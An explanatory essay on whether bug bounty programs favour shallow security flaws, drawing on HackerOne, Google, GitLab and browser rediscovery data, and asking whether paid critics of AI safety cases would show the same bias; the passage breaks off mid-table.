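# Do bug bounties favour shallow flaws, and would paid critics of AI safety cases do the same?

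## What is a bug bounty, and what makes a flaw shallow or deep?

A bug bounty program is an organization's standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of security flaws in systems it specifies. These outsiders, called hunters, search when they like and are paid only for reports the organization accepts, not for their time. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (Ruohonen and Allodi, 2018) traces the first known program to Netscape, an early maker of web browsers, in 1995. The practice became common only in the early 2010s, when Google, Microsoft, Facebook and Yahoo started programs and platforms such as HackerOne began to run them for other companies. By 2023, Google was paying 632 hunters in 68 countries across all its programs, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025).

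Critics complain that bounties draw hunters to common web flaws that they can find quickly, and away from flaws in design and logic. Ruohonen and Allodi remarked that most platforms of their day targeted low-impact web flaws. If the complaint is right, the same problem could arise if an AI developer paid outsiders to attack its safety case, the argument it gives for why a system is safe enough to use. They too might report whatever flaws are easiest to find.

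### One report, from offer to payment

Suppose a Google web service returns any user's saved home address to anyone who requests the right record number. Google's program rules include a flaw of this kind as a worked example, so we can trace how Google would set the reward for reporting it.

The hunter starts with the scope, the list of systems open to attack. Google accepts reports on almost any of its web services that handle reasonably sensitive user data, but excludes sites its vendors run and companies it bought less than six months ago. The hunter then checks the reward table, which lists kinds of flaw in its rows and ranks systems by sensitivity in its columns. In late 2025 the highest reward in the table was $101,010, for a flaw that lets an attacker run commands on Google's most sensitive servers, and the lowest was $200.

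The hunter then starts searching. Google lets hunters target only their own accounts, so ours might open two and use one to try to read the address in the other. This may take ten minutes or far longer. Wang and colleagues allow for a delay in their statistics because bugs can take months to find even after a hunter has begun to look. The reward table does not take the time spent into account.

The report must give steps that let Google's engineers reproduce the flaw and a believable account of how an attacker would use it. Google halves the reward for a poor report and raises it by half for one that also explains the root cause and proposes a fix.

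The organization then triages the report by checking whether it is valid, new and in scope, and how severe the flaw is. GitLab, a company that hosts software projects, describes this stage in its *HackerOne Process*. Staff at HackerOne validate the report first, and a GitLab engineer then reviews their work. Many reports are closed at this stage because the behaviour is an intended feature or out of scope. Most reports to Google lead to no product bug, according to Wang and colleagues.

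A valid report can still earn nothing if it is a duplicate, meaning that someone else has already reported the flaw. Google pays only the first person to alert it. GitLab checks new reports against its earlier HackerOne reports and its internal list of issues, but it pays for some duplicates. If a hunter shows that a known flaw does more harm than anyone had realized, GitLab pays the difference between the old reward and the new one. It also pays a bounty as thanks to a hunter whose report makes it realize that it wrongly dismissed an earlier one.

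GitLab scores severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard formula that combines several ratings into a score from 0 to 10. The ratings cover factors such as whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether the attacker must log in or the victim must click something, and how much data the flaw exposes. GitLab sets the bounty from that score. At Google, a panel places each flaw in the reward table and adjusts for special circumstances. Our address flaw counts as a logic flaw that exposes personal data on an ordinary Google application, and it earns $13,337.

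GitLab may pay part of a bounty at triage and the rest before it has confirmed a fix, and it publishes details of the flaw 90 days after the patch. Hunters on HackerOne also collect reputation points. According to HackerOne's *Report States*, a resolved report adds seven points, a report with no reproducible problem subtracts five, and spam subtracts ten.

### Six classes of flaw

Cross-site scripting (XSS) lets an attacker's code run in another user's browser. For example, an attacker hides a script in a product review, the shop's website displays the review unchanged, and the browser of every later reader runs the script. According to the standard definition, reproduced in the University of Bamberg's *CWE-79*, the flaw is that the software puts user input in a page without first making it harmless.

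A misconfiguration is an unsafe setting in otherwise sound software. In one scenario on myctrl.tools, a reference site for security controls, an administrator leaves a server's control panel on its default password, and an attacker logs in with it. Information disclosure is when a system or its staff reveal something that should be private, such as an access token an employee pastes into a public discussion. GitLab handles leaked tokens separately from other reports because there is no code to patch. Its engineers revoke the token and give the report no CVSS score.

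Access-control flaws are failures to check whether a user may see or do something. The home-address example is a type called an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), in which a user changes a record number in a request and receives someone else's record. CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), a joint warning by American and Australian agencies, covers only IDORs.

A business logic error is a flaw in the rules of an application. For example, a shop might let a customer claim the same refund twice, even though each step is a legitimate use of the site. A design flaw is a flaw in the plan that the programmers work from. A bank that resets passwords for anyone who knows the customer's mother's maiden name has a design flaw even if its programmers wrote every line correctly. *Insecure Design*, a text by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit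 foundation, states that even a perfect implementation cannot fix an insecure design because, by definition, the designers never created the control needed to stop the attack.

These classes overlap, so the number of "logic" or "design" reports is a poor measure of how many deep flaws were found. MITRE, a nonprofit that keeps a public dictionary of software weaknesses, files the weakness behind IDOR under business logic in its *Business Logic Errors*. Google's reward table also prices IDOR as a logic flaw. The design class is even more mixed. MITRE's *OWASP Top Ten 2025 Category A06:2025* lists violations of secure design principles alongside passwords stored as plain text, which anyone who opens the right file will notice.

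### Depth, severity and frequency

A shallow flaw is one that many searchers can find quickly, usually by applying a known pattern. A deep flaw takes long work or an understanding of the whole system to find. Depth is different from severity, which is how much harm a flaw could do if someone exploited it, and from frequency, which is how common the flaw is in the software people run. The debate over bug bounties often confuses the three. When Ruohonen and Allodi call the usual targets low-impact, they are describing severity, so we can't infer how long those flaws took to find.

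The clearest case of a shallow and severe flaw comes from First American, a large American title insurer. In 2019 a real estate developer told KrebsOnSecurity (2019), a news site on computer crime, that anyone with the web address of one valid document on the company's site could open other people's documents by changing a single digit. The developer was not a security specialist and had struggled to get a response from the company. The American securities regulator, the SEC (2021), later counted over 800 million exposed images, some with social security numbers. According to the law firm Faruqi & Faruqi (2021)'s summary of the SEC's order, the flaw was a "design defect" that had existed since 2014. ACSC's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, the Australian edition of the 2023 warning, evidently classifies it differently, as its IDOR cases include a 2019 breach of the same description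 and size. The case also shows that a shallow flaw can survive for five years, since being easy to find helps only if somebody looks and the owner responds to the report.

Deep but minor flaws leave less of a record, since few hunters write up a long search that ended in something trivial. One of Google's worked examples comes close. A hypothetical hunter reports an XSS flaw on the site of a company that Google bought, and an attacker would need a million web requests to exploit it. The report is of the highest quality and earns $300, while an easily exploited XSS flaw that affects every page translated into English through Google Translate earns $20,000. The $300 example is only an approximation because the million requests are needed to exploit the flaw, and a hunter who recognized the pattern might have found it in an hour. In a clearer, invented case, a hunter spends three weeks working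 out how five of a company's internal services pass messages to one another, and learns only that an outsider can tell whether a stranger has a free or a paid account.

CVSS also doesn't measure how hard a flaw is to find. Its attack complexity rating measures how hard a flaw is to exploit once the attacker knows about it. A program that pays by CVSS score therefore pays more for flaws that are more harmful or easier to exploit, and a flaw's depth affects the payment only incidentally.

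Statistics on frequency, which looks like the easiest of the three to measure, lean towards shallow flaws even before any hunter chooses what to look for. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) is a ranking that draws on tests of more than 2.8 million applications. It contrasts XSS, which is frequent and low in impact, with SQL injection, which lets an attacker slip commands into a database and is rare and high in impact. It measures the share of applications with at least one instance of a weakness, so an application with 4,000 instances counts the same as one with four. The larger difficulty, as OWASP concedes, is that the data largely cover what the industry can test for automatically, so flaws that no scanner finds hardly appear. For that reason, OWASP fills two of the ten places by surveying practitioners.

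### How to tell whether a flaw is deep

According to HackerOne, its customers assign or confirm the type, impact and severity of every flaw in its statistics. They do not record depth, so researchers have to infer it from other information.

One possible measure of shallowness is the rediscovery rate, the share of known flaws that a second person finds independently. If several people find the same flaw, it was probably not hard to find. But the rate also depends on how many people are looking. Suppose that each other hunter independently has a 1% chance of finding a given flaw before the owner fixes it. With n such hunters, the chance that at least one of them finds it again is 1 − (0.99)^n. That is about 10% for ten hunters and about 95% for three hundred, although the flaw is no shallower. A quick fix also lowers the rate, because it leaves less time for a second report. Duplicates are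 the nearest thing to rediscovery in a program's own records, but not every duplicate means that two hunters found the same flaw. HackerOne also applies the label to flaws that the customer's staff already knew about, and sometimes to several reports that a single fix resolves.

Hours of search come closer to what people mean by depth, but they depend on the searcher as well as the flaw. A hunter who has seen the same mistake at another company may need ten minutes where a newcomer needs a week. Wang and colleagues list luck, skill and background among the reasons a hunter's pay may not match their effort. A bigger problem is that logs of successful reports leave out unsuccessful searches, and the flaws that have taken the most hours may be the ones nobody has found yet.

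A researcher can also ask whether finding the flaw required knowledge of the whole system. OWASP's *Business logic vulnerability* offers a similar rule of thumb, that if you need to understand the business to understand the flaw, it is probably a business logic problem. Yet the page also says such flaws are often quite easy to discover without special tools. A clerk who processes refunds all day may see at once that the system would pay the same refund twice, while an expert in web security who has never worked in a shop may not. The test doesn't account for how easily some people acquire the knowledge, and it relies on judgement when a researcher would prefer a number.

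The last measure is whether an automated tool can find the flaw. It is the simplest to apply, and it has some merit because, according to MITRE, a business logic error often produces no clear fault in the code for a tool to detect. But a flaw that is hard for a tool to find may be trivial for a person to find. The weakness at First American is of a type that MITRE classes as business logic, yet a person could find it by changing one digit. Results also go out of date as tools adopt new testing methods, which OWASP says takes anywhere from weeks to years. The measure can also become circular, because OWASP complains that people too often use "business logic" to mean whatever scanners cannot find. If the term is used that way, scanners miss logic flaws by definition.

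None of the four measures is enough on its own. A flaw is deep on any reasonable reading if few people in a large crowd rediscover it, an experienced hunter took weeks to find it, and no current tool detects it. When the measures disagree, "deep" needs to be qualified by who is looking and with what tools.

### What a safety case is

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If a developer wants to release an AI model to the public, the top claim might be that the release will not give serious help to anyone planning a cyberattack on a power grid. Sub-claims support the top claim, for instance that the model cannot carry out such an attack by itself and that its filters block people who ask for help with one. The evidence for the first sub-claim might be test scores, and the evidence for the second might be records of attempts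 to get past the filters. Inferences connect the evidence to the sub-claims and the sub-claims to the top claim. Any of these parts can be flawed. A test score may be wrong, which a reader can discover by checking it against the original results. The inference from "the model failed our tests" to "the model lacks the skill" may fail because the testers gave the model fewer tools than an attacker would. Or a sub-claim may be missing because nobody considered that a thief could copy the model and run it without the filters.

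The developer's own staff are badly placed to find such gaps because they wrote the argument, share its assumptions, and usually want the release to go ahead. A critic, meaning an outsider paid for each flaw found, has the opposite interest and may know about things the developer doesn't, such as power grids. The developer might pay critics so it can fix the gaps before release, and a regulator might pay them to help it decide whether to believe the case. Wang and colleagues note that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI have launched bounty programs in recent years, as interest has grown in using them to support AI safety. A bounty on a safety case would extend payment from flaws in the system to flaws in the argument about it.

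## Which kinds of flaws do bug bounties report?

XSS was the most common flaw in HackerOne's figures in 2017, and it still is. It made up 26% of the issues hunters reported there that year, according to HTML Goodies' *HackerOne*, a short news item for web developers. Figures published a year later by Bugcrowd, a rival platform, show that only 7% of its reports fell in the most severe of its five classes, while 31% fell in the third and 26% in the fourth. Both sets fit the complaint that bounties mostly buy common, minor web flaws, although Bugcrowd's figures measure severity rather than depth.

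The mix has changed since then. The table below uses HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025), which has the fullest recent breakdown. It covers July 2024 to June 2025, when HackerOne's customers received about 84,900 valid reports and paid out $81 million. HackerOne (2026) lists 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in payouts for the following year, but its summary doesn't break them down by class of flaw. The shares and average rewards in the table are calculated from HackerOne's totals.

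| Class | Valid reports | Change on year | Share of all valid reports | Total rewards | Reward per report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSS | 13,197 | −14% | 15.5% | $8.4m | $635 |
| Improper access control | 8,787 | +18% | 10.3% | $8.8m | $1,001 |
| Information disclosure | 8,013 | −2% | 9.4% | $4.7m | $584 |
| Misconfiguration | 6,105 | +29% | 7.2% | $2.7m | $445 |
| IDOR | 6,016 | +29% | 7.1% | $7.6m | $1,265 |
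| Business logic errors | 2,001 | +19% | 2.4% | $2.3m | $1,131 |
| Privilege escalation (gaining rights meant for someone else) | 1,766 | −8% | 2.1% | $1.5m | $824 |
| Improper authentication (failing to check who a user is) | 1,737 | −9% | 2.0% | $2.4m | $1,355 |
| SQL injection | 1,213 | −23% | 1.4% | $1.3m | $1,074 |
| Improper authorization | 1,168 | −9% | 1.4% | $1.0m | $823 |
| Code injection (making a system run the attacker's code) | 1,043 | −1% | 1.2% | $1.7m | $1,645 |
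| Server-side request forgery (making a server send requests for the attacker) | 822 | under 1% | 1.0% | $1.5m | $1,851 |
| Uncontrolled resource consumption (overloading a system) | 659 | −10% | 0.8% | $1.0m | $1,554 |

XSS accounts for almost one valid report in six, and business logic errors for about one in 42. But these thirteen classes cover only 62% of valid reports. The rest have labels that HackerOne leaves out of its table, including "violation of secure design principles", the platform's closest equivalent to a class for design flaws. That label is among the ten most common in HackerOne's five-year chart. The original table lists classes almost in order of total rewards, so HackerOne probably picked the ones its customers spent most on. If so, all the reports with the design label together earned less than the $961,750 that customers paid for improper authorization.

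A November 2025 study of public HackerOne reports gives a rough idea of how large the design class is. Violations of secure design principles made up 4.6% of the reports, business logic errors 3.1% and the variants of XSS 13.8%. The last two figures are close to the shares for the whole platform, which is some evidence that 4.6% is about right. Still, public reports are a selected sample, because a company may not want to publish an embarrassing flaw and hunters have more reason to publish a clever find than a routine one. Even if the figures are accurate, there were little more than half as many logic and design reports combined as XSS reports. Some of the design reports are probably shallow, if HackerOne's label is as mixed as the MITRE category that includes passwords stored as plain text.

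### Access-control flaws have overtaken XSS

Three of the table's rows are access-control flaws: improper access control, IDOR and improper authorization. Together they account for 15,971 reports, or 19% of the total, which is more than XSS. The year before, they had fewer reports than XSS, about 13,400 compared with about 15,300, based on HackerOne's percentage changes.

The ranking depends on how finely HackerOne divides the classes. In its top ten for the year to June 2023, improper access control came first with 13% of valid reports, but only because HackerOne had split XSS into subtypes, which together were still the largest category.

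New labelling habits could also explain some of the growth. HackerOne attributes the fall in improper authorization reports to hunters and triage staff choosing more precise labels. That change can't explain much, because improper authorization fell by only about 115 reports while improper access control and IDOR rose by nearly 2,700 combined. Reports may also have moved from labels outside the table. But the longer trend is similar. IDOR reports rose 116% in five years, according to HackerOne's *3 Signals You Can’t Ignore from the 2025 Hacker-Powered Security Report*, while improper access control reports rose 66% and XSS reports only 10%.

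This may not be a move from shallow flaws to deep ones. Williams, in *How AI Security Is Transforming Offensive Security*, an article for HackerOne, argues that the growing classes, including access control, IDOR and misconfiguration, require hunters to understand how a system works. But an IDOR can be as shallow as the one at First American, and a misconfiguration can be even shallower. Misconfiguration reports grew as fast as IDOR reports, rising by about 1,370 in the year, while reports of business logic errors rose by about 320.

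Design flaws' share of valid reports has barely changed. HackerOne describes these flaws as rising because reports of violations of secure design principles grew 21% over five years, but total valid reports grew 20% over roughly the same period. The share of business logic errors rose slightly more, from about 2.1% to 2.4%, because reports of them grew 19% in a year when the total grew 7%.

### What each class pays

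An IDOR report earned $1,265 on average, almost exactly twice as much as an XSS report, and a business logic error earned $1,131. XSS made up 16% of valid reports but earned 10% of the money, while the three access-control labels earned 21%. Williams is right that hunters tend to earn more from flaws in how a system works, except that misconfiguration, one of the classes she describes as growing, pays the least of any class in the table.

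The higher bounties for IDOR flaws probably reflect their harm more than their depth. HackerOne reviewed reports to financial companies and found that IDOR flaws led to full account takeover in 40% to 70% of cases.

The average reward for a business logic error fell by about a fifth over the year, from roughly $1,420, because total rewards fell 5% while reports rose 19%. The average for XSS rose by about 8% because reports fell faster than total rewards. HackerOne's interpretation is that programs don't consistently treat logic flaws as premium findings. That may be true, but the extra logic reports may also have concerned less harmful flaws than before, and the XSS reports that disappeared may have been those with the lowest rewards. HackerOne's table doesn't separate the reports in each class by severity, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

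The averages also seem to include reports that earned nothing. HackerOne puts the average bounty at $1,090, but $81 million spread over 84,900 valid reports is $954 each, so about one valid report in eight probably went unpaid. Some organizations on HackerOne accept reports without offering rewards, and HackerOne's 2023 ranking counted reports to them. If misconfigurations make up a larger share of the unpaid reports than of the paid ones, programs that pay give more than $445 for one on average.

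Differences between customers matter even more. HackerOne lists a median reward of $3,000 for a critical flaw at software companies and $60,000 at cryptocurrency companies. A class of flaw found mostly at companies that pay more will look valuable whether it is deep or shallow.

Average payouts for the same class of flaw can vary widely between programs. Wordfence, which protects websites built with the publishing software WordPress, runs a smaller bounty program. In August 2025 it paid an average of just under $50 for XSS, its most common class, and $167 for SQL injection (Wordfence, 2025). In March 2026 it paid an average of $133 for a class equivalent to IDOR and $1,062 for path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the folder a program is meant to use (Wordfence, 2026). Server-side request forgery, the best-paid class in HackerOne's table, earned an average of $93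 that month. That average covers only six reports, so it could be quite different in another month. Even so, a hunter who used HackerOne's averages to choose which flaws to look for would do badly at Wordfence.

### Had hunters already moved on by 2019?

Bugcrowd claimed in 2019 that hunters had already moved away from easy bugs, but HackerOne's later figures give this little support. HackerOne's *The 2021 Hacker Report* (2021) records a 53% rise in submissions for improper access control and privilege escalation, but this is weak evidence for the claim because the number of hackers submitting flaws rose 63%. On average, each hacker may have sent in slightly fewer reports of this kind. Misconfiguration reports rose 310%, so if hunters were giving up one easy class of flaw, many seem to have moved to another.

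In a 2024 release carried by Business Wire, HackerOne said cross-site scripting (XSS) was still the weakness that bug bounties uncovered most often. XSS reports peaked that year. Luke Stephens, who founded the security company Haksec and hosted a discussion of the 2025 report for HackerOne, said they were now declining for the first time.

A weaker version of Bugcrowd's claim fits the data better. XSS fell from 26% of reported issues in 2017 to about 19% of valid reports in the year to June 2024 and under 16% a year later. The 2017 figure may use a different base, so the size of the fall is uncertain, but other classes were clearly growing faster. Experienced hunters may also have moved on from easy flaws while newcomers took their place. HackerOne's membership doubled to over a million in the two years before its 2021 report, and beginners probably start with known patterns. Bugcrowd could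 then have been right about the hunters it knew best, even though companies still received as many easy reports.

HackerOne makes a similar claim about the present. In *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (Zorz, 2026), its chief executive, Kara Sprague, says that 68% of hunters in a 2026 survey said they had moved towards more complex bugs with higher bounties because of AI. In the same survey, 72% named business logic flaws as their fastest-growing category. The claim may be partly true, since reports of XSS, the class that automated agents report most, have finally started to fall.

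But the survey asked 408 active hunters for their impressions. HackerOne also sells access to human hunters, so it benefits if customers believe people find what machines miss. And a class of flaw can grow quickly but remain a small share of reports. If business logic reports grew by half in the year to June 2026, far faster than the year before, they would still make up only 3.3% of HackerOne's 92,194 valid reports.

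### Do other companies receive the same mix?

Synack, which sells security testing by AI agents and human researchers, also found that these two classes were the most common. Synack (2026) analysed more than 11,000 exploitable flaws from its customers' systems in 2025 and classed 40.6% as injection and 32.8% as broken access control. Injection is a broad category of attacks that insert commands or code into a system through its inputs, and security classifications often include XSS in it. According to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026), XSS was also Synack's most common individual type, followed by authorization and permission issues.

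This agreement is less impressive given what hunters know how to test. In a survey of 245 hunters on YesWeHack, a European bounty platform, 98% were comfortable testing web applications, compared with 9% for desktop software and 6% for cryptography (YesWeHack, 2026). XSS is a web flaw, so web specialists will report a lot of it on almost any platform. The mix of reported flaws changes where companies run different technology. At blockchain companies, XSS reports were 65% below the industry average, according to the HackerOne release on Business Wire.

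The mix of flaws also changes when companies open new kinds of system to hunters. Valid reports about AI systems on HackerOne rose 210% in the year to June 2025. About a third of the increase concerned what HackerOne calls AI safety, such as unethical uses of a model, and the rest concerned security flaws such as prompt injection, in which an attacker's text overrides a model's instructions. The simplest explanation for the rise is that hunters had many more AI systems to attack. The number of programs that had AI in scope or received a valid AI report rose 270%, so AI reports per program fell by about a sixth.

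Open Bug Bounty, the platform that Ruohonen and Allodi studied, is an extreme case of a platform's scope determining which flaws get reported. It accepts only some classes of web flaw, chiefly those such as XSS that a hunter can demonstrate without breaking into the site, so a business logic error would be hard to report there. The platform's records can show how quickly hunters find and report simple web flaws, but the near absence of deep flaws isn't evidence that its hunters prefer shallow ones.

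### What a count of valid reports leaves out

Counting flaws by class gives an XSS flaw that affects one obscure page the same weight as one that exposes every customer's account. Severity ratings account for this difference, and the figures below show a larger share of serious flaws than Bugcrowd's did in 2018. On HackerOne, 28% of valid reports (23,700) were rated critical or high, as were 37% of Synack's findings. In 2025, YesWeHack's reports were 12% critical, 31% high, 49% medium and 8% low.

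These figures don't show that one platform's hunters do better work than another's. Invitation-only programs, which let a company choose hunters with the right skills, make up 91% of YesWeHack's programs and receive 65% of its reports. Customers also differ in what they ask hunters to test and how they rate harm. Changes within one platform are easier to interpret. HackerOne's critical and high reports rose 10% in a year when all valid reports rose 7%, so the average report became slightly more serious. This may have happened because hunters found more IDORs that led to account takeover, without searching any longer than before.

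The counts also leave out most of the reports that some programs receive. In August 2025 Wordfence had 117 reports in scope, 199 out of scope, 95 that it rejected and 27 duplicates. Its breakdown by class covers only the 117, about a quarter of the total. We don't know what flaws the hunters who sent the other reports were looking for, though the promise of payment attracted their work too.

Counts that leave out duplicate reports could understate how much attention shallow flaws get. If ten hunters report the same XSS flaw and one reports a business logic error, such a count shows one of each, even though ten of the eleven hunters reported XSS. YesWeHack says 12% of its reports in 2025 were duplicates, which it calls exceptionally low for the industry. A breakdown of duplicates by class would show how much repeated effort each class attracts, but the published tables cover only accepted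 reports.

Even with a complete count, we wouldn't know why some classes of flaw are reported more than others. Wordfence suggests that the most common classes in its data are often common both because they are easy to find and because they are widespread in WordPress software. XSS may lead the tables because hunters find it quickly, or because programmers make that mistake more often than most others.

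## Are deep flaws neglected, or only rarer?

We can't tell from a count of reports whether hunters neglect a class of flaw, because nobody knows how many flaws of that class exist. HackerOne's customers received 2,001 valid reports of business logic errors in the year to June 2025. That would be 80% of the errors if the customers' systems contained 2,500, but only 2% if they contained 100,000.

Software may not have a fixed number of flaws to find. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, argues that modern software always has more undiscovered flaws. He bases part of his case on Rice's theorem, a result in computing theory which implies that no general method can decide, for every program, whether the program ever does some particular thing, such as reveal a password. No method can therefore reliably list every flaw in every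 program, although a particular program could still have few.

Whether something is a flaw also depends on what the owner wants. Spring gives the example of a server that looks up internet addresses for anyone who asks, which is a flaw only if the owner meant it for local users. His analysis leaves out design flaws, so they would add to a total he already considers practically unlimited. He also quotes two less pessimistic views. Dan Geer, a security writer, believes flaws are scarce enough for someone to corner the market in them, and Bruce Schneier thinks they are plentiful but unevenly spread.

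Even if researchers knew how many logic errors existed, they couldn't tell from that alone whether hunters were neglecting them. Hunters might find only 2% because few look for them, which would be neglect, or because many look and fail, which would mean the errors are deep. Researchers have neither totals nor records of failed searches, so they rely on indirect evidence, such as how often two searchers find the same flaw.

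### Estimating how many flaws are left

Biologists can estimate the size of an animal population without counting it. They catch some animals, tag and release them, and later catch a second group. If many animals in the second group have tags, the population is probably small. *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) sets out the simplest formula for this method, which is called capture-recapture:

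estimated total = (size of first group × size of second group) / number of animals in both

Software researchers use the same formula with flaws in place of animals. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) credits one version to Geer. In it, a code review team records the flaws it finds without fixing them, and then a team of testers searches the same code.

Suppose a program contains 100 shallow flaws and 100 deep ones. Two people search it independently, and each has a 50% chance of finding any given shallow flaw and a 2% chance of finding any given deep one. On average, each finds 50 shallow flaws and 2 deep ones, or 52 in all. Their lists have, on average, 100 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 25 shallow flaws and 100 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04 deep ones in common, or about 25 in all. The formula therefore gives an estimate of 52 × 52 / 25 ≈ 108 flaws, but the program contains 200.

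Together, the two searchers would find about 79 different flaws and conclude that about 29 were left. In fact, 121 would be left, 96 of them deep.

The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. Nearly all the shared flaws are shallow, so the overlap mainly measures how well the searchers have covered the shallow ones. If the program had 1,000 deep flaws instead of 100, the estimate would rise only to about 193, though the true total would be 1,100. Agreement among finders is therefore weak evidence about deep flaws.

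Applying the formula to deep flaws alone doesn't help much either. There is a 96% chance that the two searchers find no deep flaw in common, in which case the formula divides by zero. If each found two deep flaws and one was the same, the estimate would be four.

A larger crowd would do better. Fifty searchers, each with an independent 2% chance of finding each flaw, would together find about 64 of the 100 deep flaws. This is a good argument for opening a search to outsiders, but it fails if finding a flaw takes knowledge that no outsider has, such as knowledge of a company's refund rules. In that case, adding more outsiders would not help.

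*STADS* (2018) borrows another method from ecology that doesn't require an estimate of the total. It applies to fuzzing, in which a tool runs a program on huge numbers of generated inputs and monitors how the program behaves. The chance that the next input produces a new kind of behaviour is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of inputs so far. If 50 kinds have appeared exactly once in a million inputs, the chance is about 1 in 20,000. A tester can use this estimate to decide when to stop fuzzing, but not to predict what a different kind of search would find.

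An organization could also plant flaws itself and see how many its testers find. *Vulnerability Forecasting* also mentions this approach. If the organization planted 20 deep flaws and testers reported three, they would have found 15% of them. However, it is hard to make planted flaws resemble natural ones. Anyone who can edit a web page can hide an XSS flaw in it, but a design flaw is a mistake in the plan, so planting one may mean deliberately building part of the system wrongly.

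### How often do people find the same browser flaw?

The most detailed evidence on rediscovery comes from web browsers. *The Benefits of Vulnerability Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (Atefi, Sivagnanam and colleagues, 2023) covers 25,358 valid security reports from 2008 to 2022 on Chromium, the open-source project behind most of Google Chrome, and 6,066 from 2012 to 2022 on Firefox. Both projects pay outside hunters, who wrote 12,221 of the Chromium reports and 1,837 of the Firefox ones. Staff wrote the rest.

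Atefi and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered if someone other than the original reporter also reported it. They traced each duplicate back to the original report and removed repeat reports by the same person. They also removed Firefox duplicates that existed only because Mozilla had opened a new report to fill in missing details. Their measure therefore captures rediscovery more accurately than HackerOne's broader duplicate label.

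In Chromium, people rediscovered 8.6% of flaws in stable releases, the versions that ordinary users run, and 4.3% of flaws in development releases, which are mainly for testers. In Firefox, the rates were 9.3% and 12.4% respectively. These low rates don't prove that most browser flaws are deep, because a fifth of the flaws had a fix within five days, and a hunter who suspects that someone else has already reported a flaw has little reason to file a report that will probably earn nothing.

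Chromium's stable releases had more than six times as many outside reporters as its development releases, and flaws in them took more than six times as long to fix, yet the rediscovery rate was only twice as high. Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws in stable releases are harder to find because people catch many easy ones during development. This is plausible, although they could count only the people who reported something, not everyone who looked. If they are right, which flaws reach a bounty program depends partly on how well the company tested its software beforehand.

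For each day after a flaw's first report, Atefi and colleagues also calculated the share of still-unfixed flaws that someone rediscovered that day. The share fell steeply in the first few days and then levelled off into a long tail. They infer that only a limited number of flaws are quick to find, while others may stay hidden for a long time.

This fits a division into shallow and deep flaws, but other things could produce the same curve. Atefi and colleagues suggest that people may tend to find flaws soon after programmers introduce them. They also considered whether hunters hoard flaws in development releases until they can report them in a stable one for more money, but neither company seemed to pay more for stable releases under its reward rules. Critical flaws, which people rediscover often, may also drop out of the sample early. Mozilla fixes them in 24 days on average, compared with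 183 days for low-severity flaws. That could explain some of the decline over later weeks, but probably not the fall in the first few days.

The high rediscovery rate of critical flaws is evidence against assuming that severe flaws are deep. In Chromium, critical flaws were rediscovered more often than flaws of any other severity. In Firefox, critical and high-severity flaws had higher rates than the rest. Both projects fix critical flaws fastest, so these flaws had the least time to be found twice. Atefi and colleagues attribute part of the pattern to rewards, which rise with severity and so encourage more people to look. If so, critical flaws may be no easier to find than others, but the data still give no reason to think they are harder. Low-severity flaws had the second-highest rate in Chromium, which may mean that many of them are shallow as well as minor.

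Fixing times also matter when we compare types of flaw. Permission issues had the highest rediscovery rate in Chromium, but they took 103 days to fix on average, the longest of any type listed, so people had more time to find them again. In Firefox, errors in converting one type of data into another had the highest rate. People rediscovered these often even though Mozilla fixed them in 25 days, faster than any other type listed, so they are probably shallow, at least for people who know how browsers work.

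However, browsers are unusual targets because many of their flaws are memory errors in C++ code. We can't assume that flaws in refund rules or password resets follow the same pattern.

### Do staff and hired testers find what hunters miss?

If hunters neglect certain flaws, people who search under other arrangements, such as staff, should report more of them. Atefi and colleagues found that hunters and staff reported different types of flaws, and that the differences were too large to be due to chance. In Chromium, staff most often reported code that reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it (32.5% of their reports), while hunters most often reported code that uses memory after the program has released it. In Firefox, staff reported the most flaws in the part that compiles JavaScript as it runs, and hunters in the part that handles the structure of web pages.

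So each group reports relatively few of the flaws that the other specializes in, and a company that relied on only one group would probably miss some flaws. Hunters reported more of the critical flaws than staff did, so they weren't just picking up trivial flaws that staff had ignored. We can't say which group's flaws were deeper, because neither of the two memory errors is obviously harder to find.

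In a penetration test, a company hires testers to examine a chosen system over a set period, rather than rewarding them for each flaw. According to HackerOne's report for the year to June 2024, these tests tend to find systemic or architectural flaws, such as weak cryptography and insecure design, whereas bounties find more privilege escalation and business logic errors. The complaint about bounties therefore looks half right, because paying for time may uncover more design flaws, but bounties seem better at finding business logic errors, which are also supposed to be deep.

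The comparison is weaker evidence about design flaws than it sounds, because HackerOne's press release on the same findings gave misconfigurations as its example of a systemic or architectural flaw. Misconfigurations were the most common finding in penetration tests, and many are as simple as a default password. HackerOne also rated only 16% of the tests' findings high or critical, compared with 25% for bounties. Tests averaged 12 findings each, so a typical test found about two flaws that serious.

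HackerOne sells both bug bounties and penetration tests and advises customers to buy both, so it benefits if each finds what the other misses. The systems tested also differ, because HackerOne recommends penetration tests for high-priority systems and bounties for a broader range. But it recruits its testers from the same community as its bounty hunters, so any real difference in what they find is more likely to come from the assignment than from their skills.

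A fairer comparison would use the same software throughout. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, did this with OpenMRS, an open-source medical records system with almost four million lines of code. They compared four methods, using work by 63 graduate students and a team of five researchers:

- In checklist testing, people wrote and carried out tests based on a security standard from OWASP.
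- In free exploration, each student spent three hours looking for flaws however they liked.
- Attack tools automatically sent malformed inputs to the running system.
- Code scanners searched the source code for patterns that suggest a flaw.

| | Checklist testing | Free exploration | Attack tools | Code scanners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 37 | 185 | 23 | 823 |
| More severe flaws | 32 | 165 | 17 | 142 |
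| Flaws no other method found | 11 | 157 | 13 | 822 |
| Injection flaws, including XSS | 5 | 119 | 11 | 58 |
| Authentication flaws | 13 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
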